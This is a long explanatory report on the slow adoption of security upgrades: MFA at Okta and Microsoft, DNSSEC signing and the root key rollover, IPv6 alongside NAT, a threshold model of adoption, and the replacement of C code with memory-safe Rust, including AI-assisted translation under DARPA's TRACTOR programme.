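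Okta sells login software to employers, whose administrators control everyone else's access. In January 2024, 91 per cent of these administrators used MFA, according to *Phishing-resistant MFA shows great momentum* (Okta, 2024). Okta then began to require MFA for anyone opening the administrator console, and by August 2025 the figure was 100 per cent, according to *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025). The rule did not cover ordinary employees, whose employers could still choose whether to require it. The share of all workforce users with MFA rose only from 66 to 70 per cent in the year to January 2025, and even that rise is approximate because Okta changed its counting method between the two figures.

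In August 2024 Microsoft announced that it would make MFA mandatory for Azure, its cloud computing service, in two phases. The first covered people signing in to three administration websites. By March 2025 Microsoft was enforcing it for every customer organisation, though this does not mean that every employee in them uses MFA. The second phase began on 1 October 2025 and covers people who manage Azure through other tools, such as the command line. Microsoft warned customers' top-level administrators by email and planned to extend enforcement gradually. Both phases exempt workload identities, the accounts that programs use to log in without a person.

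The strictest of these rules applied to people who had a large audience or unusual power over other people's systems. These groups are small, easy to contact and dependent on the service, so the results among them are probably close to the best a provider can achieve.

### Who uses it now

Okta's login records give the most detailed picture of MFA use at work. The pandemic boosted adoption early on, because companies had to let staff log in from home. Okta's *Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024) describes a 15 per cent rise within a few months. Okta's *Use of multi-factor authentication (MFA) nearly doubles since 2020* (2023) reports that use nearly doubled between 2020 and mid-2023. Growth has since slowed, and 70 per cent of workforce users used MFA in January 2025.

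Adoption varies widely around that average. Liu gives 87 per cent for technology companies, 52 per cent for retailers and 42 per cent for transport and warehousing. Adoption is higher at small firms (86 per cent at those with fewer than 100 employees) than at large ones (64 per cent at those with more than 20,000), according to SC Media's *Phishing-resistant authentication is taking off*. Japan reached 62 per cent, while Indian Abroad's *India emerges global leader in identity security* (2026) puts India at 89.4 per cent.

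All these people work for, or with, Okta's customers. Their employers have already paid for a product that makes MFA easier to introduce, so the share across all companies is probably lower. However, Okta's records may also undercount MFA use, since SC Media suggests that some large firms handle MFA in a separate program.

The methods these users had in January 2025 also varied in strength:

| Second step | Can a fake login page defeat it? | Share of Okta workforce users |
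|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a phone | Yes, if the user approves it | 31% |
| Code from an app | Yes | 16% |
| Code by text message | Yes | 15% |
| Phishing-resistant methods | No | 14% |

The rows overlap because some people use more than one method. Only about a fifth of the people with MFA used a phishing-resistant method, so the "70 per cent adoption" figure is a poor guide to how many employees could withstand the attack described above.

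Surveys from 2026 also suggest that defaults shape how people sign in, though they rely on self-reports. Yubico and Okta asked 1,890 technology and security professionals in nine countries how they sign in at work. The most common answer, at 43 per cent, was a username and password (Help Net Security, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, 2026). Ignorance can't be the main reason, since 87 per cent said they were familiar with passkeys. About half had received a username and password when they started their current job, and the two companies argue that people keep whatever sign-in method they get on the first day. Both companies sell alternatives to passwords, but their explanation fits the earlier evidence about defaults. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, October 2026) reported that nearly one in four security professionals said MFA was optional at their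 company.

### Replacing the first version

Attackers have adapted to the weaker methods. They got in through phishing in 23 per cent of the incidents in Microsoft's 2026 report, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). The article suggests that AI-written messages are part of the reason. Microsoft has also reported AI-assisted phishing campaigns in which up to 54 per cent of recipients clicked, compared with about 12 per cent for traditional ones. As more attackers use fake login pages, codes sent by text message protect users less, but adoption figures don't reflect this.

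In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would make passkeys the default in Entra ID, the login service that organisations use for Microsoft's products and many others, and stop sending codes by text message and phone call. The schedule is now as follows:

- From 1 September 2026, Microsoft gradually enables passkeys for people who use text or voice codes, and prompts them to register one when they log in.
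- On 1 February 2027, it stops sending the codes to most users. Anyone with no other second step must then register a passkey before logging in.
- On 1 July 2027, the same happens to Global Administrators, who have the highest level of control over an organisation's accounts, and to external users.

The first step began on time. The original plan had a single cut-off in February, but Microsoft (2026) added the July date in a notice to administrators in mid-September. The accounts that could do the most damage if an attacker took them over therefore keep the weak method five months longer. Microsoft may have wanted to avoid locking out the people who would have to help everyone else. According to *Microsoft Entra ID SMS And Voice Authentication Retirement* (Nair, 2026), both dates still stood at the end of November.

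Keeping to the schedule won't necessarily get users to act, because the autumn phase puts little pressure on them. By default they can postpone the prompt as often as they like, @IT reports, and an organisation can opt out until February. The rollout's effect on users will be clearer once the prompt starts blocking logins.

Organisations can still use text codes after that by paying an outside telecom company to send them. The dates apply only to Microsoft's public cloud. According to *Sms Voice Retirement* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Microsoft's documentation, the dates don't cover the versions of the service that businesses use for their own customers' logins.

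Microsoft argues that text and voice codes, the weak form of MFA that spread first, brought MFA to billions of people who would otherwise have had none. When GitHub kept text messages as an option, Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, similarly agreed that attackers can easily phish the codes but thought offering them was better than removing them. GitHub's users did partly move away from text messages. The share of second steps that relied on them fell by almost 25 per cent in a year, and users registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys within about nine months.

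The weak version can also make the strong one easier to introduce. Microsoft prompts people to set up the stronger method just after they complete an MFA login, when it has some assurance that it is asking the right person. People who never adopted MFA won't see that prompt. The drawback is a second round of registration, support and persuasion, which has started before the first is over.

This second round is moving faster than voluntary adoption did on Twitter, but it will still take years. In 2023 fewer than 4 per cent of Okta's workforce users had used a phishing-resistant method, according to Okta's *New report reveals trends in secure sign-in* (2023). The share was 8.6 per cent in January 2024 and 14.0 per cent a year later. SC Media calculated that it could pass half by January 2028 if it kept growing exponentially. A logistic curve through the last two figures reaches half in spring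 2028 and 90 per cent in 2032, taking about eight years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and nearly all the growth came from FastPass, Okta's own product. A deadline like Microsoft's could speed up adoption, and old software could slow it.

In a 2026 survey of financial firms, more than half said that between 50 and 74 per cent of their applications and infrastructure were legacy systems. MFA of any kind protected 74 per cent of their cloud applications on average but only 50 per cent of their legacy applications, according to Help Net Security's *Only 28% of financial workforce MFA is phishing-resistant* (2026). The firms named legacy infrastructure, technical complexity and tight budgets among the main barriers to giving up passwords. The survey's sponsor, Secret Double Octopus, sells MFA for legacy systems and says that firms can add it without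 replacing them.

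## Why have DNSSEC and IPv6 taken more than twenty years?

Nobody can force all the organisations that would have to adopt DNSSEC or IPv6 to do so, whereas GitHub could make its contributors set up a second login step by threatening to lock them out. Both upgrades also change how different organisations' machines work together, so the benefit to each organisation depends partly on what the others have done. By 2025, two decades after the core of its current version appeared, DNSSEC protected about 7 per cent of domain names. IPv6 took about 30 years to reach half of Google's users.

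Part of the delay came before anyone could adopt DNSSEC. Yang, Osterweil and colleagues note that the Internet Engineering Task Force took over a decade and several revisions to develop it, although its cryptography looks simple. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky publicised a practical way to plant forged answers in lookup servers, and the operators of the root, the top level of the directory, began signing it in 2010. *DNSSEC* (2014), a paper for the Virus Bulletin security conference, counts Kaminsky's attack among the catalysts for adoption but finds DNSSEC still far from the mainstream six years later.

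### How a signed lookup works

When a laptop needs the address of www.example.org, it asks a resolver, a lookup server that the user's internet provider usually runs. The resolver works down the directory from the root to .org and then to example.org. With DNSSEC, each level has a private key for signing its records and a public key for checking them. Each level also publishes a fingerprint of the public key one level down. These fingerprints form the chain of trust, and checking it is called validation:

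1. The resolver starts with its own stored copy of the root's public key.
2. It asks a root server, which points it to the .org servers and supplies a signed fingerprint of .org's key. The resolver checks the signature with the root's public key.
3. It fetches .org's public key and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint. A .org server then points it to example.org's servers and supplies a signed fingerprint of example.org's key.
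4. It fetches and checks example.org's public key in the same way, then asks for the address of www.example.org. The address comes with example.org's signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the resolver passes the address to the laptop. If it is wrong, the resolver returns an error and the page doesn't load.

If the owner of example.org hasn't adopted DNSSEC, the .org server sends a signed statement that no fingerprint exists for that domain, and the resolver accepts an unsigned answer. Without that statement, an attacker could remove the signatures from a protected domain's answers and make the domain look unprotected.

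Most laptops and phones don't check DNSSEC signatures themselves, according to *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. An attacker between a device and its resolver can therefore still change the answers the device receives.

### Two adoption rates

DNSSEC adoption has to be measured in two ways because domain owners must provide signatures and resolvers must check them. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts the share of internet users whose resolvers check signatures (validation) at 36 per cent in 2025, and the share of domain names with an unbroken chain of trust from the root (secure delegation) at 7 per cent. As CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026) points out, people in the industry tend to quote the higher figure, but only the lower one reflects what domain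 owners have chosen to do.

A few companies largely determine the validation rate. In 2023 the rate was about 30 per cent, and APNIC attributed roughly half of that to the free public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare. About 85 per cent of users relied on their internet provider's resolver, so a provider could turn on validation for its customers without asking them to do anything. Huston's *Some DNSSEC Measurements* gives 2025 rates of 95 per cent for the US provider Comcast, 90 per cent for Mongolia and 60 per cent for India. CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover* cites figures from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, showing that the rate has reached 53 per cent in Africa and is near 98 per cent in Ghana.

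Providers can also turn validation off again. Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, lists Romania (9 per cent) and Portugal (10 per cent) among the places where this has happened. Providers have some reason to hesitate over validation, because if the owner of a popular site makes a signing mistake, their customers can't reach the site, while customers of competitors that don't validate can. The customers who can't reach it will probably blame their provider.

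Signing depends on millions of domain owners, and many who try don't finish. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) scanned 287.6 million domains in April 2025 and found 5.5 per cent correctly signed. Another 1.1 per cent had signatures but no fingerprint at the level above, so resolvers treated them as unsigned. The scan covered only part of some national domains, including the heavily signed .nl, which may be why the signed share it found is below 7 per cent.

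The missing fingerprints result from how the industry divides the work. Suppose a bakery buys its domain name from one company, the registrar, and uses another, the DNS operator, to run the servers that answer lookups. After turning on signing at the DNS operator, the bakery must copy the fingerprint into a form on the registrar's website, and the registrar sends it to the registry, the organisation that runs .org. If the bakery forgets the form, its signatures have no effect. If it later moves to another DNS operator and leaves the old fingerprint in place, validation fails and many visitors can't reach its site.

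Failures of this kind are fairly common. Misell and colleagues found 640,000 domains that failed validation, about 4 per cent of those with a fingerprint. Missing fingerprints are harder to interpret, because not every owner wanted one. More than a third of the domains missing one were at the website builder Wix, which may have been running a test, and some 160,000 belonged to Cloudflare customers who had apparently switched DNSSEC off.

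When the registrar and the DNS operator are the same company, it can do all of this for the customer. The scan shows how much that matters:

| DNS operator | Domains scanned | Correctly signed |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 56.4 million | 0.2% |
| Cloudflare | 27.8 million | 2.9% |
| Namecheap | 10.3 million | 1.2% |
| Google Domains (now Squarespace) | 9.9 million | 45.3% |
| OVH | 2.7 million | 43.9% |

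Google Domains and OVH sign domains by default. Most of the other large operators treat DNSSEC as an advanced or paid feature, and seven of the top twenty don't offer it. Misell and colleagues suspect that many Google Domains and OVH customers turned signing off because they wrongly saw it as a liability. However, customers' reasons can't be determined from the scan, and some of the unsigned domains may be older than the default.

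Signing also creates ongoing work. Owners should replace their keys from time to time, and when they replace the key whose fingerprint the registry holds, they have to update the registry too. Resolvers keep copies of old records for hours or days, so the owner has to publish the new key, wait, and then remove the old one. Renewing a web certificate doesn't require this coordination.

Technical skill doesn't fully explain which organisations adopt DNSSEC. Ramil Mastiyev's survey, published in CircleID, covered 905 domains of well-known organisations in twelve sectors. Governments outside the United States had signed 33.8 per cent of their domains, the largest cloud companies 20.4 per cent and sports brands 2.9 per cent. Mastiyev concludes that signing depends on whether an organisation treats it as routine maintenance. His sample is small and he chose it himself, but a shortage of engineers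 can't explain why the largest cloud companies lag behind these governments.

Many of the most popular domain names are unsigned. In 2023 these included google.com, amazon.com and microsoft.com, and only about 3 per cent of the queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names. Huston reported the same share in 2025. APNIC combined the 3 per cent with the 30 per cent validation rate and estimated that DNSSEC protected about 1 per cent of all lookups. HTTPS, by contrast, spread from large sites to smaller ones.

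### Registries that paid for signing or automated it

Some national registries have much higher DNSSEC adoption than the average. About 60 per cent of .nl names had DNSSEC by February 2023, which APNIC credits to incentives that included payments. The Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains had all passed 50 per cent by August 2022, when .com was still below 10 per cent. The Swiss government gives registrars financial incentives. Misell and colleagues think this is why six of the twenty DNS operators that do most to support automated signing are Swiss.

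A discount for each signed name rewards registrars as much for signing an unused name as for signing a bank's, and many .nl names have no real website. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a better measure of how registrars respond to a discount than of how many Dutch internet users are safer.

Automation removes the form that the bakery had to fill in. The bakery's DNS operator publishes a signed record containing the fingerprint it wants listed, and the registry collects the record and updates its entry for the domain. When the key changes later, the old key signs the request, so the registry can verify who sent it. The first fingerprint is harder to automate because the domain doesn't yet have a key that the registry trusts. A 2024 standard solves this by having the DNS operator publish a second copy of the request under its own domain, which already has a complete chain of trust.

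The registries for .ch, .cz, .se and several other national domains already automate this work in some form. Most are in European countries where signing was already common, so automation may not have caused their high signing rates. The 2024 standard was still rare when Misell and colleagues ran their scan. Only three DNS operators supported it, on 272,000 domains, though they had set it up correctly on 99.9 per cent of those domains.

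In 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published guidelines for automating fingerprint updates safely. They tell a registry to reject any update that would break validation. They also recommend that resolvers keep a new fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that an owner can quickly undo a mistake. This reduces the risk of a long outage, which APNIC says has kept cautious owners from adopting DNSSEC.

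### Changing the root key

Replacing the root's key shows how fast DNSSEC can change when software makes the change automatically. Every validating resolver needs a copy of this key. If the root starts signing with a new key that a resolver doesn't have, that resolver's users can no longer look up names.

ICANN and Verisign, which helps run the root, publish the new key next to the old one and sign it with the old one. A resolver that sees the new key with a valid signature for 30 days automatically adds it to the keys it trusts. The wait guards against theft, because an attacker who published a false key would have to stay in control for more than a month before resolvers accepted it (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

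The latest key appeared in the root on 11 January 2025. The share of reporting resolvers that trusted it jumped as soon as the 30 days were over and reached up to 90 per cent by March. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) compares this with the first replacement, which ICANN completed in 2018. The two curves are nearly identical, and both were above 95 per cent after about 500 days. Validation itself gained only about six percentage points between 2023 and 2025. But the resolvers that picked up the key had already adopted DNSSEC, and their software contained the update procedure from the start.

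The 95 per cent is also a share of resolvers that report their keys, and one resolver may serve a single laptop or millions of people. Huston (2026), in *Rolling the Root Key*, tried to count users instead by placing test lookups in online advertisements. By this measure, fewer than 20 per cent of the users behind validating resolvers clearly had the new key in April 2026. He found the result improbable, and adding one more lookup to the test lowered the figure from 17 to 12 per cent, so the method was evidently unreliable. Five months before the switch, he wrote that "we just don't know" how many users were ready.

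The switch to the new root key on 11 October 2026 went well. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, which runs Japan's national domain. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated complaints. One administrator reported undelivered email on servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, and the owner of an ASUS router said that its software included only the old key. If most users of validating resolvers had relied on ones without the new key, the failures would have been obvious. Domain owners did not need to do anything, as Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* had told its Czech readers beforehand.

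The human part of the work was much slower. ICANN postponed the first switch from 2017 to 2018 because some resolvers seemed not to have the new key. Many of the warning signals were false, but the extra year gave staff time to contact software developers who had forgotten to update the key in their code. ICANN then planned to change the key every three years, but the second switch came eight years after the first. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies at which officials handle the key in person. ICANN also had to discard a key from 2023 because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the devices that protected it.

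In July 2026 about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still held the original key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. The next replacement will be a bigger change because it also introduces a different signature method. IANA, the ICANN department that manages the root, plans to generate the new key in April 2027, according to its schedule, *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The current type of key is due to retire in 2029.

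### IPv6 and the addresses that can be shared

IPv6 faces a more basic obstacle because it is incompatible with IPv4. Every packet of data sent over the internet carries the sender's and receiver's addresses. An IPv4 packet has room for 32-bit addresses, but IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, so a device that supports only IPv4 can't read an IPv6 address or write one on a packet. Engineers looked for a design that would incorporate IPv4 unchanged and let the two communicate directly, but APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) says these approaches did not prove viable.

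A network operator that adopts IPv6 has to keep running IPv4 alongside it or pay for equipment that translates between the two. It can't stop paying for IPv4 until almost everything its customers want is available over IPv6, and some code-hosting sites and national broadcasters still can't be reached that way.

Meanwhile, network operators found a way to make the old addresses go further. With network address translation (NAT), a household needs only one public address:

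1. A laptop requests a web page, using a private address that works only inside the home.
2. The router replaces the private address with its own public one, adds a port number, and notes which device that number stands for.
3. The website sends the page to the public address and port number.
4. The router looks up the port number and forwards the page to the laptop.

There are about 65,000 port numbers, so one address can serve many devices. Internet providers also use NAT to put many households behind a single address. NAT makes networks more complex and makes it harder for an outside computer to start a connection to a device at home. But a provider could install it and benefit immediately, whatever other networks did. NAT removed the emergency that was supposed to make everyone adopt IPv6.

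By April 2026, 50 per cent of Google's users were connecting over IPv6, while APNIC's worldwide estimate that month was 42 per cent. Google counts the people who use its services, whereas APNIC tests people through online advertisements and weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. The two organisations mostly agree about individual countries, so the weighting probably explains most of the gap. APNIC suggests treating the two figures as the ends of a likely range.

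One reader of APNIC's article objected that Google can't measure China, and guessed that the true figure for IPv6 adoption was between 65 and 75 per cent. APNIC's estimate gives China its full weight and is still lower than Google's, so the guess looks too high.

The worldwide average has climbed fairly steadily since 2018, but the curves for individual countries, including India, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, have very different shapes. A single mobile operator can change a country's figure quickly because it assigns an address to every phone on its network, and modern phones already support IPv6. If an operator with 40 per cent of a country's users switches to IPv6, the national share can rise by up to 40 percentage points without those customers doing anything.

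APNIC's main example is Reliance Jio, which opened its Indian mobile network to the public in 2016. As a new company, it had no IPv4 network to protect and would have needed a huge number of scarce IPv4 addresses. Building on IPv6 can be cheaper for a newcomer from the first day. Older providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted to get their money's worth from it.

### A model of stalled adoption

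Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, describe the common problem with a simple model. Let b(n) be what an organisation gains by adopting a technology when n others have already done so, and let c be what adoption costs it. The gain grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as n rises. An organisation that loses nothing by waiting will adopt only when

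b(n) > c

If b(n) is below c when n is small, nobody wants to go first, even if everyone would be better off once all had adopted. The value of n at which b(n) overtakes c is the tipping point, after which adoption continues without further help.

Suppose there are 1,000 domain owners, and adoption costs each of them €40 a year and brings each a benefit of 10 cents a year for every other adopter, so b(n) = 0.10 × n. Seventy owners have adopted for reasons of their own. The next owner would gain €7 and pay €40, so adoption stops at 7 per cent. If all 1,000 adopted, each would gain €99.90, or €59.90 after costs. The tipping point is 400 adopters, where the benefit to the next owner equals the €40 cost.

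There are several ways to get adoption past the tipping point. A government could order another 331 owners to adopt. The next owner would then gain €40.10 and adopt voluntarily, as would everyone else. A subsidy of €35 would lower the cost to €5, less than the €7 the next owner already stands to gain, and could end once enough owners had adopted. Automation that lowered the cost by the same amount would work as well and wouldn't need continued funding. Ozment and Schechter add that one large organisation can adopt for its own internal benefit and so push the total past that point, as companies did when they bought fax machines to connect their own offices.

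The model needs some changes to fit DNSSEC, because a domain owner gains nothing directly when another owner signs. In *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment*, Lian, Rescorla and colleagues (2013) explain that signing protects only visitors whose resolvers validate, and cuts off some visitors whose resolvers are faulty. At a validation rate of 36 per cent, an owner gets at most about a third of the possible protection. An internet provider that turns on validation gets even less, since only about 3 per cent of lookups involve a signed name. Each group's gain is low partly because the other group has done so little.

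For most domain owners, the cost and risk of signing seem to matter more than the number of users who validate. If owners were only waiting for more users to validate, the growth of validation should have brought a surge in signing. The number of signed .com names did grow from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, but that was still only 4.3 per cent of the total. A few companies' defaults may account for much of the growth, since Google Domains alone had 4.5 million signed names across all top-level domains in 2025.

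The model fits IPv6 better. NAT lowered b(n) by giving providers another way to connect more customers, and having to run IPv4 and IPv6 together kept c high. Jio is an exception, as the model would predict, because its costs were unusually low and its need for addresses unusually great. HTTPS had less of this problem because browsers had supported it since the 1990s. A website that turned it on could protect its visitors immediately, even if no other site did.

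### Is DNSSEC still worth adopting?

In the model, everyone gains if everyone adopts. Some experts doubt that this is true of DNSSEC. Huston points out that the popular unsigned domain names all have web certificates. If a forged DNS answer sends a browser to an attacker's machine, that machine can't present a valid certificate for the real site, and the browser warns the user. The success of HTTPS may therefore have removed much of the reason to adopt DNSSEC. Huston finds it "often challenging to identify the incremental benefit" of signing, and he thinks the operators of popular names fear an outage from a DNSSEC mistake more than an attack.

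In the example, suppose HTTPS reduces each owner's benefit from 10 cents to 3 cents per other adopter. Even if all 1,000 owners adopted, each would gain only €29.97 and pay €40. There would be no tipping point, and low adoption would be a sensible choice rather than a failure of coordination.

Supporters of DNSSEC reply that forged answers and hijacked internet routes are real threats, and that certificates don't cover everything. Email servers, for example, often deliver messages without requiring a valid certificate. Certificates also depend on DNS. Before Let's Encrypt issues one, it looks up the domain to check that the applicant controls it, so an attacker who could forge the answer might obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site. Certificate authorities make this harder by checking from several places on the internet, but validating a DNSSEC signature on the answer would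 rule out the forgery.

This reply shows that DNSSEC still has some value, but not that the value exceeds the cost for a typical small site. Lower costs would change that calculation even if Huston is right about the benefit. If adoption costs €5 and each other adopter adds 3 cents of benefit, the example again has a tipping point, at 167 adopters.

The .com domain may soon test whether paperwork is what keeps owners from signing. Registries for international domains such as .com need ICANN's approval to automate the handling of fingerprints, and .com has 159.4 million names, 42 per cent of the world's total. The published guidelines answer the technical questions that ICANN's advisers had raised, but CircleID reported in August 2026 that approval was still pending. If .com owners still don't sign once the process is automatic and safe, paperwork will be a less convincing explanation for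 slow adoption.

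## How fast can unsafe code be replaced with memory-safe code?

Moving to a memory-safe language takes much less coordination than adopting DNSSEC or IPv6, because a program written in Rust can work alongside programs written in C and is safer even if nobody else switches. The main obstacle has been the amount of old code. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite one billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Dan Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to automate such rewrites.

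Two developments have reduced the obstacle to replacing unsafe code. Google made Android much safer by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. AI systems can now translate hundreds of thousands of lines of code in days, although confirming that a translation behaves like the original takes longer.

### How a memory error works

Wallach's example is a short C program that checks a password. An attack on it can go like this:

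1. The program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the user's input. Next to the buffer it stores a number called "success", which starts at 0.
2. The user types twelve characters, and the program copies them into the buffer without checking the length.
3. The first eight characters fill the buffer. The other four overwrite "success", which is no longer 0.
4. The program compares the input with the real password. They don't match, so it leaves "success" as it is.
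5. The program lets in anyone for whom "success" isn't 0, including this user.

This is a buffer overflow. An attacker can use similar errors to run their own code on the machine by giving the program a carefully chosen input. Wallach attributes roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors in C and C++.

Rust prevents overflows by keeping track of the length of every array and piece of text. If a program tries to write past the end of one, it stops with an error instead of overwriting the data next to it in memory.

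Another common error is to hand back a piece of memory and then keep using its old address, by which time the memory may hold something else. Rust's ownership rules prevent this:

- Every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory automatically when the owner is gone.
- Other parts of the program can borrow the data. Several can read it at once, or a single one can change it, but not both at the same time.
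- No part of the program can keep borrowed data for longer than the data exists.

The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks these rules. Suppose one part of a program deletes a customer's record while another part still holds the record's address. The Rust compiler will not build this program, but a C compiler usually will, and the error may then appear only when an attacker exploits it.

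Some jobs, such as controlling hardware or calling a function written in C, need operations that Rust's compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe", which reviewers can search for. The amount of code in these blocks is a rough measure of how much risk remains. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in logic, such as a rule that gives the wrong person access to a file.

### Android's record

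Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent by 2024, according to figures that IFP cites. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025. Vander Stoep published that figure in November, but expected little change by the end of the year because Google normally allows 90 days for a patch.

Memory flaws can also become a smaller share of all flaws because other kinds become more common. In 2019 Android had about 3.2 memory flaws for each flaw of another kind, and if memory flaws made up 20 per cent of the total, it would have 0.25. If the number of other flaws stayed constant, that change would mean about 92 per cent fewer memory flaws.

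By late 2025, Android contained roughly 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. These figures give a 5,000-fold difference, but Google claims only that it is more than 1,000-fold. The caution is sensible because one flaw is a tiny sample and people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. Even if 20 more flaws turned up in the Rust code, its rate per million lines would still be more than 200 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

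The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones that use Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with regions that programs cannot access, so the overflow would have crashed the program without corrupting other data. Such crashes also helped Google find the flaw. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, so defences like Scudo remain useful.

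Rust also made the developers' work easier. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Some developers wrote both kinds of code, but their tasks weren't identical, so part of the difference may come from Rust's use in newer components. Still, an organisation that sees such gains has a reason to adopt Rust even if it never expects an attack, while few domain owners have a comparable reason to adopt DNSSEC.

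### Why Google could leave the old code alone

Google's strategy was to prevent flaws in new code. It works because memory flaws are concentrated in recently written or changed code. As people use and test code, they find its flaws and fix them. If developers then leave the code alone, it gains no new ones.

A half-life gives a simple model of this decay. If old code contains N0 undiscovered flaws today and half of them disappear every h years, the number left after t years is

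N(t) = N0 × 2^(-t/h)

Suppose the old code contains 1,000 flaws with a half-life of two years. There will be 500 left after two years, 250 after four and 125 after six. Rewriting everything on the first day might have removed all 1,000, but ordinary maintenance removes 875 in six years.

The number of memory-safety flaws found each year will approach zero only if developers stop adding new ones. Suppose they have long been adding 100 a year and finding 100 a year. If all new code becomes memory-safe, the number they find falls to 50 a year after two years and 12.5 after six. If half of the new code is still in C++, the number falls only to 56 after six years and never goes below 50.

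Android's figures give a rough check on the model. The ratio of memory flaws to other flaws fell by a factor of almost 13 between 2019 and 2025, or by half about every 1.6 years. This suggests that a half-life of around two years is plausible for code that gets as much attention as Android's. The 1.6 years is not a measurement of the half-life itself, because Google was moving its new code to memory-safe languages gradually and improving other defences at the same time.

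The same flaws could last for decades in a small library that nobody examines. AI tools that find flaws could shorten the flaws' half-life, provided that defenders find them before attackers do.

Even at Google, changing the language of new code took several years. From 2020 to 2022, its Android developers added very little Rust compared with C++. They added about as much Rust as C++ in 2024, and slightly more Rust than C++ in the first three quarters of 2025. These figures are for net additions to the code that Google writes itself, excluding Java and Kotlin, two memory-safe languages that Android also uses.

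Google could choose a language for its own developers and train them in it, but nobody has that control over open-source software, where each project has its own maintainers. Hurley (2024) cites a report by international agencies that found memory-unsafe code in 52 per cent of 172 critical open-source projects. A project counts if it has even one unsafe component, so the figure does not measure how much of the code is unsafe.

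### Linux, Chromium and Windows

Other large codebases are replacing selected parts. The developers of Linux, the operating-system core that Android and most servers use, accepted its first Rust code in 2022. Google enabled Rust in Android's version of Linux with release 6.12, which includes its first Rust driver in production use. Google is working with Arm and Collabora on a Rust driver for graphics chips. Much of this code must control hardware directly, so it needs unsafe blocks, with comments stating the rules developers must follow by hand.

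Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, have replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. A parser turns a file into data the program can use. It is often the first code to handle a file from a stranger, which makes it an attractive target. Wallach says hand-written parsers are "arguably" the source of 80 per cent of the disclosed vulnerabilities in C and C++.

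Microsoft also uses Rust in production. IFP says Microsoft uses tools, including AI, to translate key code into Rust. Linux, Chromium and Windows remain mostly C or C++, so their makers still depend on finding and fixing flaws in the old code.

### Why C is hard to translate

A pointer in C is just a memory address. It doesn't record whether one item or a thousand are stored there, which part of the program should free the memory, or whether other parts are using it. Rust requires all of this information. The original programmer may have known it without writing it down, so a translator has to infer it from how the rest of the program uses the pointer.

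Sometimes a C declaration doesn't even specify the type of the data. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe a C structure with a field called "hash_table" that is declared as a pointer to data of an unspecified type. The type can be worked out from a function elsewhere in the program. If a translator guesses it wrong, every later function that uses the structure may need rewriting.

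Rule-based translators avoid the problem by keeping the pointers. C2Rust, the best known, converts each C construct into an equivalent in unsafe Rust, so its output keeps most of the dangers of C. In an example from Wallach, it turns a few-line program that greets the user by name into a page of unsafe code.

Large language models can instead infer what the programmer meant. When Wallach asked Google's Gemini for a safe translation of the password program, it replaced the eight-byte buffer with one that can hold text of any length, which removed the overflow. It also handled the case where the user supplies no password. However, a model can make a plausible guess that is wrong. Galois, a research company working on TRACTOR, warns on its *CRISP & CLEAR* project page that relying only on AI leads to compiler errors and unpredictable "hallucinations". The company is combining models with rule-based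 analysis that guides them and checks their work.

### What AI translators have achieved

DARPA announced TRACTOR, a program to translate C code into Rust, in July 2024, and six teams started work in June 2025. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of producing code that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory is the evaluator. In early 2026, Wallach said it was too soon to declare any team a winner.

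Intel's entry, IDEAS, translates a program one piece at a time, starting with the pieces that others depend on. Ordinary software selects the model's input, and the compiler rejects any unsafe code in the translation. The tool then puts each new piece into the original C program and runs the tests. If a test fails, it translates that piece again from scratch.

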